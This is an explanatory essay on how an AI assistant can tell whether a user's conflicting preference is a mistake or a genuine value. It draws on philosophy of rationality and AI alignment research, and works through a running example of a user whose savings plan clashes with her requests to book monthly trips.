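# When an AI may treat a human preference as a mistake rather than a value

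## What it means to call a preference a mistake

To carry out tasks for people, such as booking travel, moving money and answering mail, AI assistants need some idea of what those people want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend or value, usually call these wants preferences. A person's preferences can conflict with each other or with the person's plans and beliefs. When they do, an assistant has to judge whether it is seeing a mistake or something the person cares about. Philosophers of rationality have argued for decades over how anyone could tell.

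Suppose a user, Dana, intends to save $12,000 in twelve months. She believes this requires setting aside $1,000 a month, but she does not intend to do so, and she asks her assistant to book her a $600 trip every month.

Dana can put this right in three ways. She could drop the end, which means giving up the plan to save $12,000 this year or replacing it with a smaller one. She could revise her belief that she needs to set aside $1,000 a month, perhaps because a bonus due in the autumn will cover much of the sum. Or she could adopt the means and start setting aside the $1,000. Each of these changes is a repair because it removes the clash by altering one of the clashing attitudes.

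Whether the trips are a problem depends on which repair Dana makes. If she drops the plan, they no longer threaten it. If she finds that she can reach $12,000 without the monthly deposits, they may be harmless. They become a real problem if she commits to the deposits, and then only if she can't afford $1,600 a month. The trips may therefore be the only part of Dana's case that isn't a mistake, even though they look like the most obvious one.

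### Mistakes and values

In philosophy, an attitude is a mental state such as a belief, desire, preference or intention. A set of attitudes is incoherent when they clash in a way that makes it irrational to hold them all together. An end is something a person intends to achieve, as opposed to a means of achieving it. Intending is more than wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who would like to own a BMW but does not intend to work the kind of job that would pay for one, which is not incoherent. Dana is means-end incoherent because she intends an end, believes a means is necessary for it, and does not intend the means.

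Another kind of mistake that matters for assistants is akrasia, which means believing that one ought to do something, all things considered, but not intending to do it. Dana would be akratic if she believed that she ought to stay at home this month but didn't intend to.

A person has a preference cycle when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dana would have one if she preferred a trip to a new laptop, the laptop to another $600 in savings, and the savings to the trip.

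A preference is a mistake when it does not fit the user's own concerns or reasons, so that acting on it does not serve her. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. A preference is a value when it expresses what she cares about, which gives anyone acting for her a reason to respect it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) similarly distinguishes values, which are supposed to be what people really care about, from preferences, which depend on how people currently understand their options, and from goals, which are often strategies for pursuing a value.

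Dana's preference for trips could be a mistake or a value, and her request to the assistant would be the same either way. If she books trips out of habit and comes home each time wishing she had kept the money, the preference may well be a mistake. If her closest friends have moved away and she travels to maintain those friendships, the preference expresses a value, and the savings plan may need to be reconsidered instead.

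### Structural and substantive rationality

Philosophers distinguish two ways a person's attitudes can go wrong. They can fail to fit together, whatever their content, which is a failure of structural rationality, or they can fail to respond correctly to the reasons the person has, which is a failure of substantive rationality. *Structural Rationality* (Kiesewetter and Worsnip 2023) illustrates the first with someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires taking the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it. An observer can see that this person is irrational without knowing anything else about them. The paper's example of the second is someone who gambles their life savings on a horse race. That person's attitudes may fit together, but there are strong reasons against the bet.

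The observer of the would-be medical student knows less than it may seem, because structural irrationality usually lies in a combination of attitudes rather than in any one of them. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine a man who believes both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will reject the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but they can agree that he should not hold both. Similarly, an assistant can establish that Dana's three attitudes do not fit together without having any view on whether she should save or travel.

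Someone's attitudes can be incoherent without any single one being a mistake. Dana's reasons may permit her to save this year without requiring it. Her intention to save and her lack of interest in monthly deposits would then each be fine alone, and only the combination would be at fault. Dana could also be entirely coherent and still be making a mistake, for example if she put $1,000 every month into an account paying 2 percent while owing the same amount on a credit card at 25 percent, and had never compared the two rates.

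### Why the question arises for AI

Many AI systems learn what people want from what they do. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and infers the reward function, a score that ranks outcomes from better to worse. The standard version of the problem assumes that the behaviour is optimal, so Dana's failure to save is simply evidence that she would rather spend. Language models learn in a related way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they favoured. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that this technique treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

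That matters because people want things at several levels. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish short-term wants, instrumental goals, the longer commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. A single choice can come from any of them. Dana's trip may be a short-term want that interferes with a goal, or it may be part of her idea of who she is. Kanwal and Tran include coherence among the things an AI system should protect as a person's preferences develop. That seems reasonable, but coherence alone does not determine which level should change when they conflict.

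Even detailed data about a person can leave their goals unclear. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that infers a person's long-term goals from screenshots of their everyday computer use. In the paper's example, someone prices a move to another city in a spreadsheet and messages a partner about schools there. This person may be building a stable home for a growing family, or may be leaving a community where they no longer belong. A system that infers goals without the person's input has to impose one reading, so Tempo lets users edit its inferences. In a week-long trial, 14 participants rated the inferences as fairly accurate, averaging 1.25 on a scale from −3 to +3. The trial was small, and the participants were already comfortable with AI tools. Asking users also had limits. One participant could tell that an inferred goal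 was wrong without knowing what the right one was, and several accepted inferences they found validating without checking the evidence.

People's written instructions can also conflict with their choices. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 adults in the United States chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received only a person's choices, another received only the instructions, and each predicted what that person would pick in 13 new pairs. The predictions based on choices were right 74 percent of the time, and those based on instructions were right 71 percent of the time. The two sets of predictions differed in 25 percent of cases.

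Ellis and Huang then looked at what a model does when it has both sources and they conflict. Claude followed the instructions in 67 percent of its conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had conflicts in 28 percent of cases and followed the instructions in 49 percent of them. Claude's approach was not obviously better, since, judging by the averages, the prediction from choices was right in roughly 56 percent of the cases where Claude's two predictions differed.

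Much of this gap seems to come from people describing their preferences badly rather than from incoherence in Dana's sense. When Claude itself wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, a copy that followed them was right 73 percent of the time. An assistant that treated every such gap as irrationality would misjudge many of its users.

### What "follow the user's preferences" leaves open

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that talk of aligning AI with what people want conflates several different targets. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, list them as instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. An assistant can follow an instruction without doing what the user intended. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says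 "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

Dana's case is harder because the assistant may understand her request perfectly. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) briefly defines the targets, and these definitions lead to different advice in her case.

| Target | What the assistant does | What this means for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Book the trips |
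| Intentions | What she means it to do | Book the trips, unless she took it for granted that they would fit her savings plan |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Probably book the trips, and read her failure to save as a preference for spending |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Depends on which repair a rational and informed Dana would make |
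| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Depends on whether the savings or the trips do her more good |
| Values | What people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Probably permits either |

"Values" in the last row means moral values. This sense is narrower than the one in which Dana's friendships are one of her values, and it is of little help in deciding how she should spend her own money.

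The first three targets favour the trips whether or not the person is making a mistake. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accordingly treats preferences as proxies for values, not as targets. Informed preferences do allow for mistakes, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that learning methods which try to remove cognitive biases could count as attempts to recover them. But as Shen and colleagues observe, researchers must then correct the preferences they see. To do that, they need a theory of which preferences are errors, and the appeal to informed preferences does not supply one.

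Researchers can easily supply such a theory without noticing. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a template for writing test scenarios in which a user's long-term goal and present preference clearly conflict. In the template, satisfying the preference counts as sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of telling them the truth. In many scenarios this will be fair. But a researcher who graded Dana's assistant this way would have assumed from the start that the trips were the problem, without considering that she might do better to change the plan.

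### Three questions

The assistant may be wrong to think Dana is making a mistake. She may be expecting a bonus she has not mentioned, or she may have given up the savings plan last week.

If there is a mistake, the assistant still has to work out which attitude is mistaken, and three accounts of rationality compete on this question. The Humean account, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, holds that reason can correct Dana's beliefs and her choice of means but not her ultimate ends. The structural account treats coherence as a demand in its own right, and Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue in *Which Reasons?* that this demand cannot be the same thing as responding to reasons. Philosophers dispute whether the structural account leaves all three repairs open to her. The reasons-first account explains rationality, including coherence, by how well reasons support each attitude,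 so the assistant would have to ask what reasons there are for the savings, for the belief and for the trips.

Whether a preference is a mistake is a separate question from who may correct it. A bank clerk who sees that a customer is about to waste money does not gain the right to refuse the withdrawal. Paternalism means interfering with someone's judgment, or substituting one's own for it, for that person's good, and an assistant can be paternalistic even when it is right about the mistake. Gabriel and Keeling hold that an assistant is aligned with a user if it benefits her when she asks it to and in the way she expects. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives its models a somewhat more active role. They should help users make their own best decisions, which includes working to understand their goals and offering critical feedback. Dana asked for a booking, so under Gabriel and Keeling's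 standard it is unclear whether she has invited any comment on her savings. OpenAI's standard gives the assistant some licence to raise the subject before it books.

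## Checking that the user's attitudes really conflict

An assistant has to infer Dana's attitudes from what she says and does. Suppose that in January she wrote "This is the year I save $12,000" and agreed that it would take $1,000 a month. By March she has moved nothing into savings, and she asks for a $600 trip every month. This suggests means-end incoherence, which would require her to hold three particular attitudes at the same time, but her messages and bank records are also consistent with several other explanations.

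### Desires and intentions

The January message may have expressed a wish rather than an intention. People can want incompatible things without being irrational. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. One of these desires will go unsatisfied, but only intending to do both would be irrational. Likewise, if Dana would like to have $12,000 and would also like to travel, she isn't irrational just because her salary can't cover both.

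A desire counts in favour of an option, while an intention settles what to do. An assistant can therefore look for signs that Dana treats saving as settled. A remark like "I'd love to save more" is not such a sign, but opening an account for the money or turning down other spending because of the plan would be.

Preferences need separate treatment because they compare two options after weighing the reasons for each. A user can want both the trip and the money without conflict, but preferring each to the other is a conflict.

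### Changes of mind

Dana made her request two months after her message. If her rent went up in February and she gave up the plan, she had the intention in January but no longer had it in March, so she never held all the conflicting attitudes at the same time.

Philosophers call a requirement synchronic if it concerns attitudes held at one moment, and diachronic if it links attitudes held at different times. Dana does not violate a synchronic requirement of means-end coherence here. Even when attitudes conflict at a single moment, the person may not be at fault if the conflict is recent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss "rational delay", the idea that people with limited minds deserve no criticism for taking time to adjust to new circumstances. If Dana learned only this morning that her plan requires monthly deposits, she can hardly be blamed for not yet intending to make them. How long such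 a delay can last seems to depend on the person and the situation, and Kiesewetter and Worsnip doubt that there is a general rule.

Some philosophers hold that it is also irrational to abandon an intention arbitrarily. If Dana drops the plan whenever she sees a cheap flight and takes it up again every payday, she may be irrational in this way even though her attitudes are coherent at each moment. This differs from means-end incoherence, and establishing it requires evidence that nothing relevant changed between the payday and the flight. An assistant that stores users' old statements without dates cannot tell the two problems apart.

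### Options that the user cannot rank

Suppose the assistant offers Dana pairs of options to learn what she prefers, and her answers don't fit together. She may have no preference between some of the options. In a paper summarised in his *Publications to 5 July 2023*, the philosopher John Broome calls two things incommensurate when neither seems better but they don't seem equally good either.

The small-improvement test distinguishes options a person hasn't ranked from options she values equally. Suppose Dana has no preference between a weekend in Lisbon and $600 in savings. The assistant then adds free breakfasts to the trip, which she clearly prefers to the trip without them. If she had valued the original trip and the savings equally, the breakfasts would break the tie and she would now choose Lisbon. If she still has no preference, then her preferences don't rank the trip against the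 money, and she was never indifferent between them.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain these cases. Ruth Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Broome thinks "better" is vague, much as it can be vague which of two colours is redder. An assistant doesn't need to decide between these views, because on either one Dana can lack a ranking without having made a mistake.

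An assistant that accepts only definite answers can make a user's preferences look cyclic when they aren't. Suppose Dana prefers the trip with breakfasts to the plain trip. If she has to choose, she picks the plain trip over the savings, and the savings over the trip with breakfasts. If the assistant records all three answers as preferences, they form a cycle, although only the first answer expressed a preference.

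Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make this point mathematically in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They imagine a person with two utility functions, each of which scores options by one of her concerns. Two options are incomparable for her when one scores higher on the first function and the other scores higher on the second. If she has to choose anyway, she puts a weight *w* on the first score and 1 − *w* on the second, and *w* varies a little from one choice to the next.

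For example, suppose Dana's trip scores 3 points higher on friendship and the savings score 2 points higher on financial security. If *w* is her weight on friendship, the trip wins when 3*w* is greater than 2(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 0.4. If *w* averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will pick the trip about 84 percent of the time. Given the same choice twice, she will choose differently about 27 percent of the time.

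An observer who assumes that Dana has a single utility function will attribute her reversals to random error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that choices like hers approximately follow the formula commonly used for such errors, except that the apparent error is larger when her concerns favour different options. When both concerns favour the same option, she chooses it every time. So if Dana reverses herself mainly when choosing between friends and money, and is consistent elsewhere, incomparability is a better explanation than carelessness. She may also reverse herself when two options are nearly equal in value, but then a noticeable improvement to one should make her choose it consistently.

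In the paper's model, an assistant that is certain what a person wants, and regards her as error-prone, never does best by leaving the decision to her. A rational user who is misread as error-prone can therefore lose the decision because of how the assistant asked its questions. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they cannot compare two options, and note that the comparisons used to train language models generally don't allow this.

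Their claim that the imagined person is fully rational is debatable. Someone who gives friendship a weight of 0.6 on Monday and 0.35 on Tuesday, for no reason, might seem irrational. The best defence is that she had no exact weight to begin with and had to make one up when the assistant insisted on an answer.

### Options described too coarsely

A cycle can also come from how an observer describes the options. The standard example is Maurice, from Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home when he could climb would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because that choice seems cultured to him.

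Maurice's explanation makes sense, and it suggests that "staying at home" covers two options. With these separated, his ranking from best to worst is:

1. staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home when he could have climbed

Redescribing the options can remove an apparent cycle in someone's preferences, and sometimes the redescription is plainly right. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one to be polite. These choices look cyclic, but nobody would call the guest irrational.

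Broome worries that the same move works on every cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates this with Herb, an investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. He can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different investments, and his cycle disappears too. Anyone can relabel options this way, so the rule that people who prefer A to B and B to C must prefer A to C would constrain nothing.

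Broome concludes that we have to rule out some distinctions between options as irrational. One way is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Another is to allow the distinction but require people to be indifferent between the two outcomes unless there is such a difference. Both are a problem for what Broome calls the moderate Humean, who accepts any preferences as long as they are consistent. To keep the consistency rules from being empty, the moderate Humean would have to say that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

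It is hard to say which distinctions should count. Filipović imagines that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. It seems impossible to tell whether this justifies treating home as two options without first deciding whether his preference is reasonable, which is what the distinction was supposed to help with.

The philosopher James Dreier replied to Broome in 1996 that redescribing the options commits Maurice to new preferences. Maurice now prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he must also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can imagine that last choice but never face it, because staying home is cowardly whenever he could have climbed. If he would still rather climb when no cowardice is at stake, his preferences are inconsistent. Dreier adds that Maurice has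 to care about how the two options are related. If he just hadn't noticed the cycle, redescribing his options doesn't make his preferences consistent.

Filipović objects that Herb can also pass this test if his imaginary preferences match his real ones. Mamou objects that reasonable people can fail the test. For example, Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but because Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She would rather ski than stay at home in any case, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. Dreier could respond by testing every imaginary comparison, though Mamou thinks this would demand too much of people.

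A simpler approach is for the assistant to test the distinction that the user's explanation relies on. In the earlier cycle, Dana prefers a trip to a laptop, the laptop to $600 in savings, and the savings to the trip. She might explain that travelling feels irresponsible when she could have saved the money, but not when she would only have bought a laptop. In that case, she should prefer a trip without that feeling to the savings. If she says she would still take the savings, her explanation doesn't remove the cycle. This test won't catch someone like Herb, whose feelings fit his choices perfectly. For him, it is more useful to ask whether the distinction affects the return he says he wants.

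Mamou rejects Broome's conclusion about Humeans, arguing that consistency rules apply only once a description includes everything the person cares about, and that choosing the description is a separate task. This point applies to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a hypothetical disease threatens 600 people. Most participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the certain outcome was worded as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. Mamou notes that this is inconsistent only if the two wordings describe the same thing to the participants. An assistant can reasonably assume that they do when the outcomes are deaths, but it should notice that it is making this assumption.

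### Inconsistent beliefs that may be reasonable

Some inconsistencies that survive these checks may still be reasonable. In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains errors. Her beliefs cannot all be true, and she may know this, yet she seems sensible and modest. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5 percent.

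According to Kiesewetter and Worsnip, some philosophers think structural and substantive rationality conflict in this case, because the evidence supports beliefs that don't fit together. Others, including Worsnip, deny that the author is even structurally irrational. Either way, she would gain nothing by giving up the preface or by ceasing to believe her book.

Dana might likewise trust each of the forty figures in her budget and still expect some of them to be wrong. An assistant shouldn't call that a mistake or talk her out of keeping money aside for surprises. But her conflicting beliefs are reasonable only because small risks of error add up over many figures. With three claims that are each 99 percent likely, the chance that all are true is still 97 percent. The preface paradox therefore does little to excuse a conflict between two or three confident beliefs, and it doesn't directly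 concern intentions.

### Misreading the user

The assistant may have misunderstood. Perhaps Dana pays $1,000 a month toward a loan through her employer and counts that as saving. Interpretive charity is the practice of assuming, where the evidence allows, that people's attitudes make sense together and in their circumstances. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we could not understand others at all without assuming they are largely rational.

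Worsnip's account of incoherence also supports charity. In *Fitting Things Together*, he proposes that attitudes are incoherent when part of having them all is being disposed to revise at least one under "full transparency", roughly when one is consciously aware of all of them at once. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of someone who believes she can go shopping today only if she gets on her bike now, but who doesn't intend to get on it. If she is fully aware of both the belief and the lack of intention, and has no inclination to change either, then arguably she doesn't intend to go shopping.

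Suppose Dana sees the savings plan, the $1,000 figure and the missing deposits side by side. If she says she gave up the plan weeks ago, the assistant had misread her. If she says she had better start making deposits, her attitudes were probably incoherent until then. If she agrees with every item but feels no pull to change anything, Worsnip's account suggests that she doesn't really intend to save.

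That last inference is open to doubt. Some people seem to be akratic while being fully aware of the clash and feeling no pressure to change. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip acknowledge, the account seems to imply either that such people don't exist or that they aren't structurally irrational. *What (in)coherence is not*, a reply to Worsnip, argues that the account fails to cover some combinations of attitudes and counts people as incoherent merely for having a single attitude.

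In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, Fullhart and Martinez defend a rival account on which attitudes are coherent, roughly, when it is logically possible to satisfy them all together. This explains why it is incoherent to intend both to save the money and to spend it. The account has more trouble explaining why akrasia is incoherent, because Dana's belief that she ought to stay at home can be true even while she carries out her intention to travel.

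The philosopher Wooram Lee takes a stronger view than Worsnip and argues that a person's beliefs and intentions always cohere while they are active in thought or action, because we cannot make sense of someone whose active beliefs and intentions conflict. If Lee is right, an assistant that thinks it has found such a conflict in a user must have misread her.

But an assistant can be too charitable. If it always looks for an innocent reading, it will always find one, just as Herb can always relabel his shares. Standard inverse reinforcement learning has this problem because it assumes that behaviour is optimal, which leaves no room for mistakes. A sensible limit is to accept an innocent reading of Dana's behaviour only if something besides that behaviour supports it, such as a rent increase or a record of loan payments.

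### A checklist for Dana

| Check | Dana may have no conflict if | The conflict looks real if |
|---|---|---|
| Desire or intention | She only said it would be nice to save | She opened an account and planned around the target |
| Timing | She dropped the plan in February | She still has the plan and has known about the deposits for weeks |
| Ranking | She can't rank the trips against the savings and has not committed to either | She has committed to saving and still makes no deposits |
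| Description | She meant to save only what was left after visiting friends | She meant to save the full $12,000, visits included |
| Reasonable inconsistency | She trusts each budget figure but expects a few to be wrong | The clash is between the plan, the $1,000 figure and the missing deposits |
| Misreading | She is paying off a loan and calls it saving | She sees all three facts together and agrees that something has to change |

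## Which repairs wide-scope and narrow-scope requirements allow

If Dana's case passes these checks, the conflict is real. She can end it by starting the deposits, dropping the plan or revising her belief that the deposits are necessary. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires her to make the deposits or only to end the conflict in one of these ways.

### Two ways to state the requirement

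The disagreement is about where the words "rationality requires" go in a conditional sentence. The formulas below follow Way's *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements* (2011). R(…) means that rationality requires something of Dana, I(…) means that she intends it, and B(…) means that she believes it. E stands for saving the $12,000, M for making the monthly deposits, and H for staying at home this month. ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

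| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end, narrow scope | [I(E) ∧ B(M is necessary for E)] → R(I(M)) | If Dana intends to save $12,000 and believes the deposits are necessary, then rationality requires her to intend to make them |
| Means-end, wide scope | R([I(E) ∧ B(M is necessary for E)] → I(M)) | Rationality requires of Dana that, if she intends to save $12,000 and believes the deposits are necessary, she intends to make them |
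| Anti-akrasia, narrow scope | B(I ought to H) → R(I(H)) | If Dana believes she ought to stay at home, then rationality requires her to intend to stay at home |
| Anti-akrasia, wide scope | R(B(I ought to H) → I(H)) | Rationality requires of Dana that, if she believes she ought to stay at home, she intends to stay at home |

In a narrow-scope requirement, R covers only the last attitude. Given her plan and her belief, Dana must intend to make the deposits.

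In a wide-scope requirement, R covers the whole conditional. Logicians treat this kind of conditional as false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, so the requirement bans only that combination of attitudes. Dana satisfies the means-end requirement if she intends to make the deposits, gives up the plan or stops believing that the deposits are necessary. She satisfies the requirement against akrasia if she intends to stay at home or stops believing that she ought to.

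Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that wide-scopers can state the ban on the combination without using the word "if". This is a reply to critics who accuse wide-scopers of misunderstanding what "if" means in ordinary English.

The means-end requirement also needs a small qualification, which Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* takes from Broome. The requirement applies to Dana only if she believes that she won't make the deposits unless she intends to. If her employer automatically moved $1,000 into savings every month, she could reach her goal without intending any deposits, and there would be nothing wrong with her attitudes.

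Anyone who violates one form also violates the other. Dana violates both when she has the plan and the belief but doesn't intend to make the deposits. Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, attributes to Broome the general thesis that replacing one form with the other doesn't change who counts as fully rational. The forms differ only in what they require Dana to do next, so an assistant can't find out which one is right by watching her.

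### Symmetry and detachment

Kiesewetter and Worsnip illustrate the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who believes she ought to end all human life. She doesn't intend to do it, so she is akratic.

Under the wide form, Ava can comply by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. Philosophers call the wide form symmetric because it treats these two changes alike. Under the narrow form, she can comply only by forming the intention.

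The narrow form also allows the following argument:

1. If Ava believes she ought to end human life, rationality requires her to intend to end it.
2. Ava believes she ought to end human life.
3. Therefore, rationality requires her to intend to end it.

This argument is valid because anyone who accepts "if P then Q" and P must accept Q. Philosophers call this step detachment because it separates a requirement to have one attitude from the condition attached to it.

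The same step fails with the wide form. Suppose a restaurant doesn't let guests wear trainers with a suit. A guest who arrives in both could change either one, so it doesn't follow that he must take off the trainers. Likewise, the wide form requires Ava not to have the belief without the intention, but her having the belief doesn't settle whether she should drop it or form the intention.

The conclusion about Ava follows from the wide form only with a further principle, factual detachment, which holds that if P is true and rationality requires that if P then Q, then rationality requires Q. Most philosophers reject this principle, and the restaurant example shows why. The principle would require the guest to remove his trainers because he is wearing a suit, and also to remove his suit because he is wearing trainers. Likewise, Ava would have to form the intention because she has the belief,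 and drop the belief because she lacks the intention.

Preference cycles cause a similar problem for narrow scope. Under a narrow-scope requirement, if Dana prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must not prefer Z to X. In her cycle of trip, laptop and savings, each pair of preferences rules out the third, so she would have to give up all three, although giving up one would break the cycle. Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, state the wide-scope alternative, which prohibits only having all three preferences together. Narrow-scopers can accept this requirement because, as Demircioglu (2024) describes their view in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, they hold only that some requirements have narrow scope.

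### The bootstrapping objection

Michael Bratman and John Broome object that narrow-scope requirements allow what philosophers call bootstrapping, in which people create reasons out of nothing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, and rationality requires Ava to intend to end human life, then she ought to intend it solely because of her own crazy belief.

Means-end requirements have the same problem. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* gives the example of someone who wants to poison a rich aunt and concludes that they ought to give her cyanide. A case closer to an assistant's work is a version of Dana who is determined to save $3,000 a month and believes she must stop buying her heart medication to do it. Under the narrow form, rationality requires her to intend to stop buying it, but few people would want an assistant to remind her of that requirement.

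In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) argues that intentions don't create reasons. If they did, merely deciding to do something unjustified could make it something one had to do. On Broome's view, intending an end places people under a strict requirement about how their attitudes relate to each other, but this requirement doesn't justify any of those attitudes.

Narrow-scopers could weaken their claim and say that the intention gives Dana only some reason to take the means. Way objects that this no longer explains what is wrong with means-end incoherence. People constantly fail to do things they have some reason to do, and usually that is fine. But someone who intends to ride a rollercoaster, believes this requires standing in line, and doesn't intend to stand in line has definitely gone wrong.

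Niko Kolodny instead keeps the narrow form and denies that people always have reason to be rational. On his view, rationality requires Ava to intend something terrible, but it doesn't follow that she ought to intend it. Way still thinks the narrow form is implausible. If Dana's belief that she ought to travel comes from wishful thinking, her intention to travel would be irrational too, and it is strange to claim that rationality requires an irrational intention.

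Saving $12,000 is a sensible goal, so it sounds natural that Dana should make the deposits. The bootstrapping cases show that this impression depends on the goal being sensible, not on the logic of means and ends. According to Fogal and Risberg, wide scope is now the dominant version of the view that coherence is a matter of requirements, and narrow scope has largely fallen out of favour.

### Dropping the plan under narrow scope

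The narrow form requires Dana to intend to make the deposits only while she has both the plan and the belief. If she drops the plan, the requirement no longer applies. Similarly, if a town requires dog owners to buy a licence for each dog, an owner who gives her only dog away no longer needs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* notes that giving up an end can seem more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

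Even if narrow-scopers are right, an assistant can't conclude that Dana must make the deposits regardless of what she decides. Once she tells it to forget the plan, the narrow-scope requirement gives it no basis for urging her to make them. The requirement also doesn't permit anyone else to enforce it. It concerns what Dana must intend, and she wouldn't gain that intention if the assistant transferred the money without asking.

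### The asymmetry objection

Narrow-scopers also have a serious objection to the wide form. Suppose Dana believes she ought to stay at home this month but doesn't intend to. She could form the intention, or she could tell herself that there's nothing wrong with leaving, since she's going to leave anyway. Either way she is no longer akratic. The philosopher Mark Schroeder calls the second response rationalization, and he objects that the wide form treats it as no worse than following one's conscience.

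Schroeder uses the example of Freddie to make the same point about means and ends. Freddie is keen to dance and believes that he can do so only by going to a party, but he doesn't go. If he then changes his mind about whether there will be dancing, his attitudes fit together better, but Schroeder denies that this is a rational way to resolve the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise observes that giving up the belief about the means seems less rational than giving up the end or intending the means.

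In his version of the objection, Kolodny proposes that a wide-scope requirement is genuine only if a person can reason her way out of the conflict in each direction. The wide-scope ban on akrasia fails this test because people reason from the contents of their attitudes. Dana can reason from "I ought to stay at home" to an intention to stay. But the lack of an intention has no content, so she can't reason from it to giving up her belief.

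Errol Lord, another defender of narrow scope, complains that since Broome's 1999 paper philosophers have almost always treated the narrow-scoper as a "naive foil".

### Rules about what an attitude may rest on

Way, Broome and John Brunero reply that satisfying a wide-scope requirement is only part of being rational, because it also matters what a person bases an attitude on. Broome calls the rules about this "basing permissions" and "basing prohibitions". For example, Dana may base an intention to stay at home on her belief that she ought to, but she may not drop that belief on the basis that she isn't going to stay.

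Philosophers already need such rules for other purposes. For example, someone can believe the right thing because of wishful thinking, and a ban on combinations of attitudes doesn't cover that fault. Way gives two explanations of which bases are good. One requires a basis to preserve correctness, much as a valid argument preserves truth. If Dana ought to stay at home, then intending to stay is correct. But it can be true both that she will travel and that she ought not to, so her prediction that she will travel is no basis for dropping the belief that she ought to stay. The other requires that the content of a belief would be a reason if it were true. The fact that Dana is going to travel isn't a reason against staying at home.

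Schroeder foresaw a reply of this kind and argued that it fails. If a further rule forbids Dana to change her belief, she can satisfy both rules only by forming the intention, and the wide-scope requirement has become the narrow-scope one. Way answers that basing rules only forbid her to change the belief for a bad reason, so she remains free to change it for a good one.

Way also rejects Kolodny's test. Suppose Dana knows that she ought to stay at home because she has promised to look after her sister's children. She can still be akratic. But Kolodny's test implies that the ban on akrasia applies to her only if she can rationally stop believing something she knows, which is too much to ask.

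This reply seems to succeed, and it makes the wide-scope view more useful to an assistant. Dana may revise the $1,000 figure because her employer has confirmed a bonus, but not because she dislikes the figure. She may drop the plan because a friend has fallen ill and needs visits. The assistant can't tell just from seeing her drop the plan whether her reason was good, so it would have to find out what prompted the change.

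A prediction of failure can be a decent basis for dropping a plan, even though it is a poor basis for deciding that one never ought to have acted. Way thinks it is typically irresolute to give up an end because one isn't going to take the means. This is less clear if Dana has tried and failed to make deposits three years running, because she then has good evidence that the plan will fail. Keeping it could be costly, for instance if she signs an expensive lease because she is counting on the $12,000. Kiesewetter has argued that people who keep intentions they won't carry out are liable to waste resources in this way.

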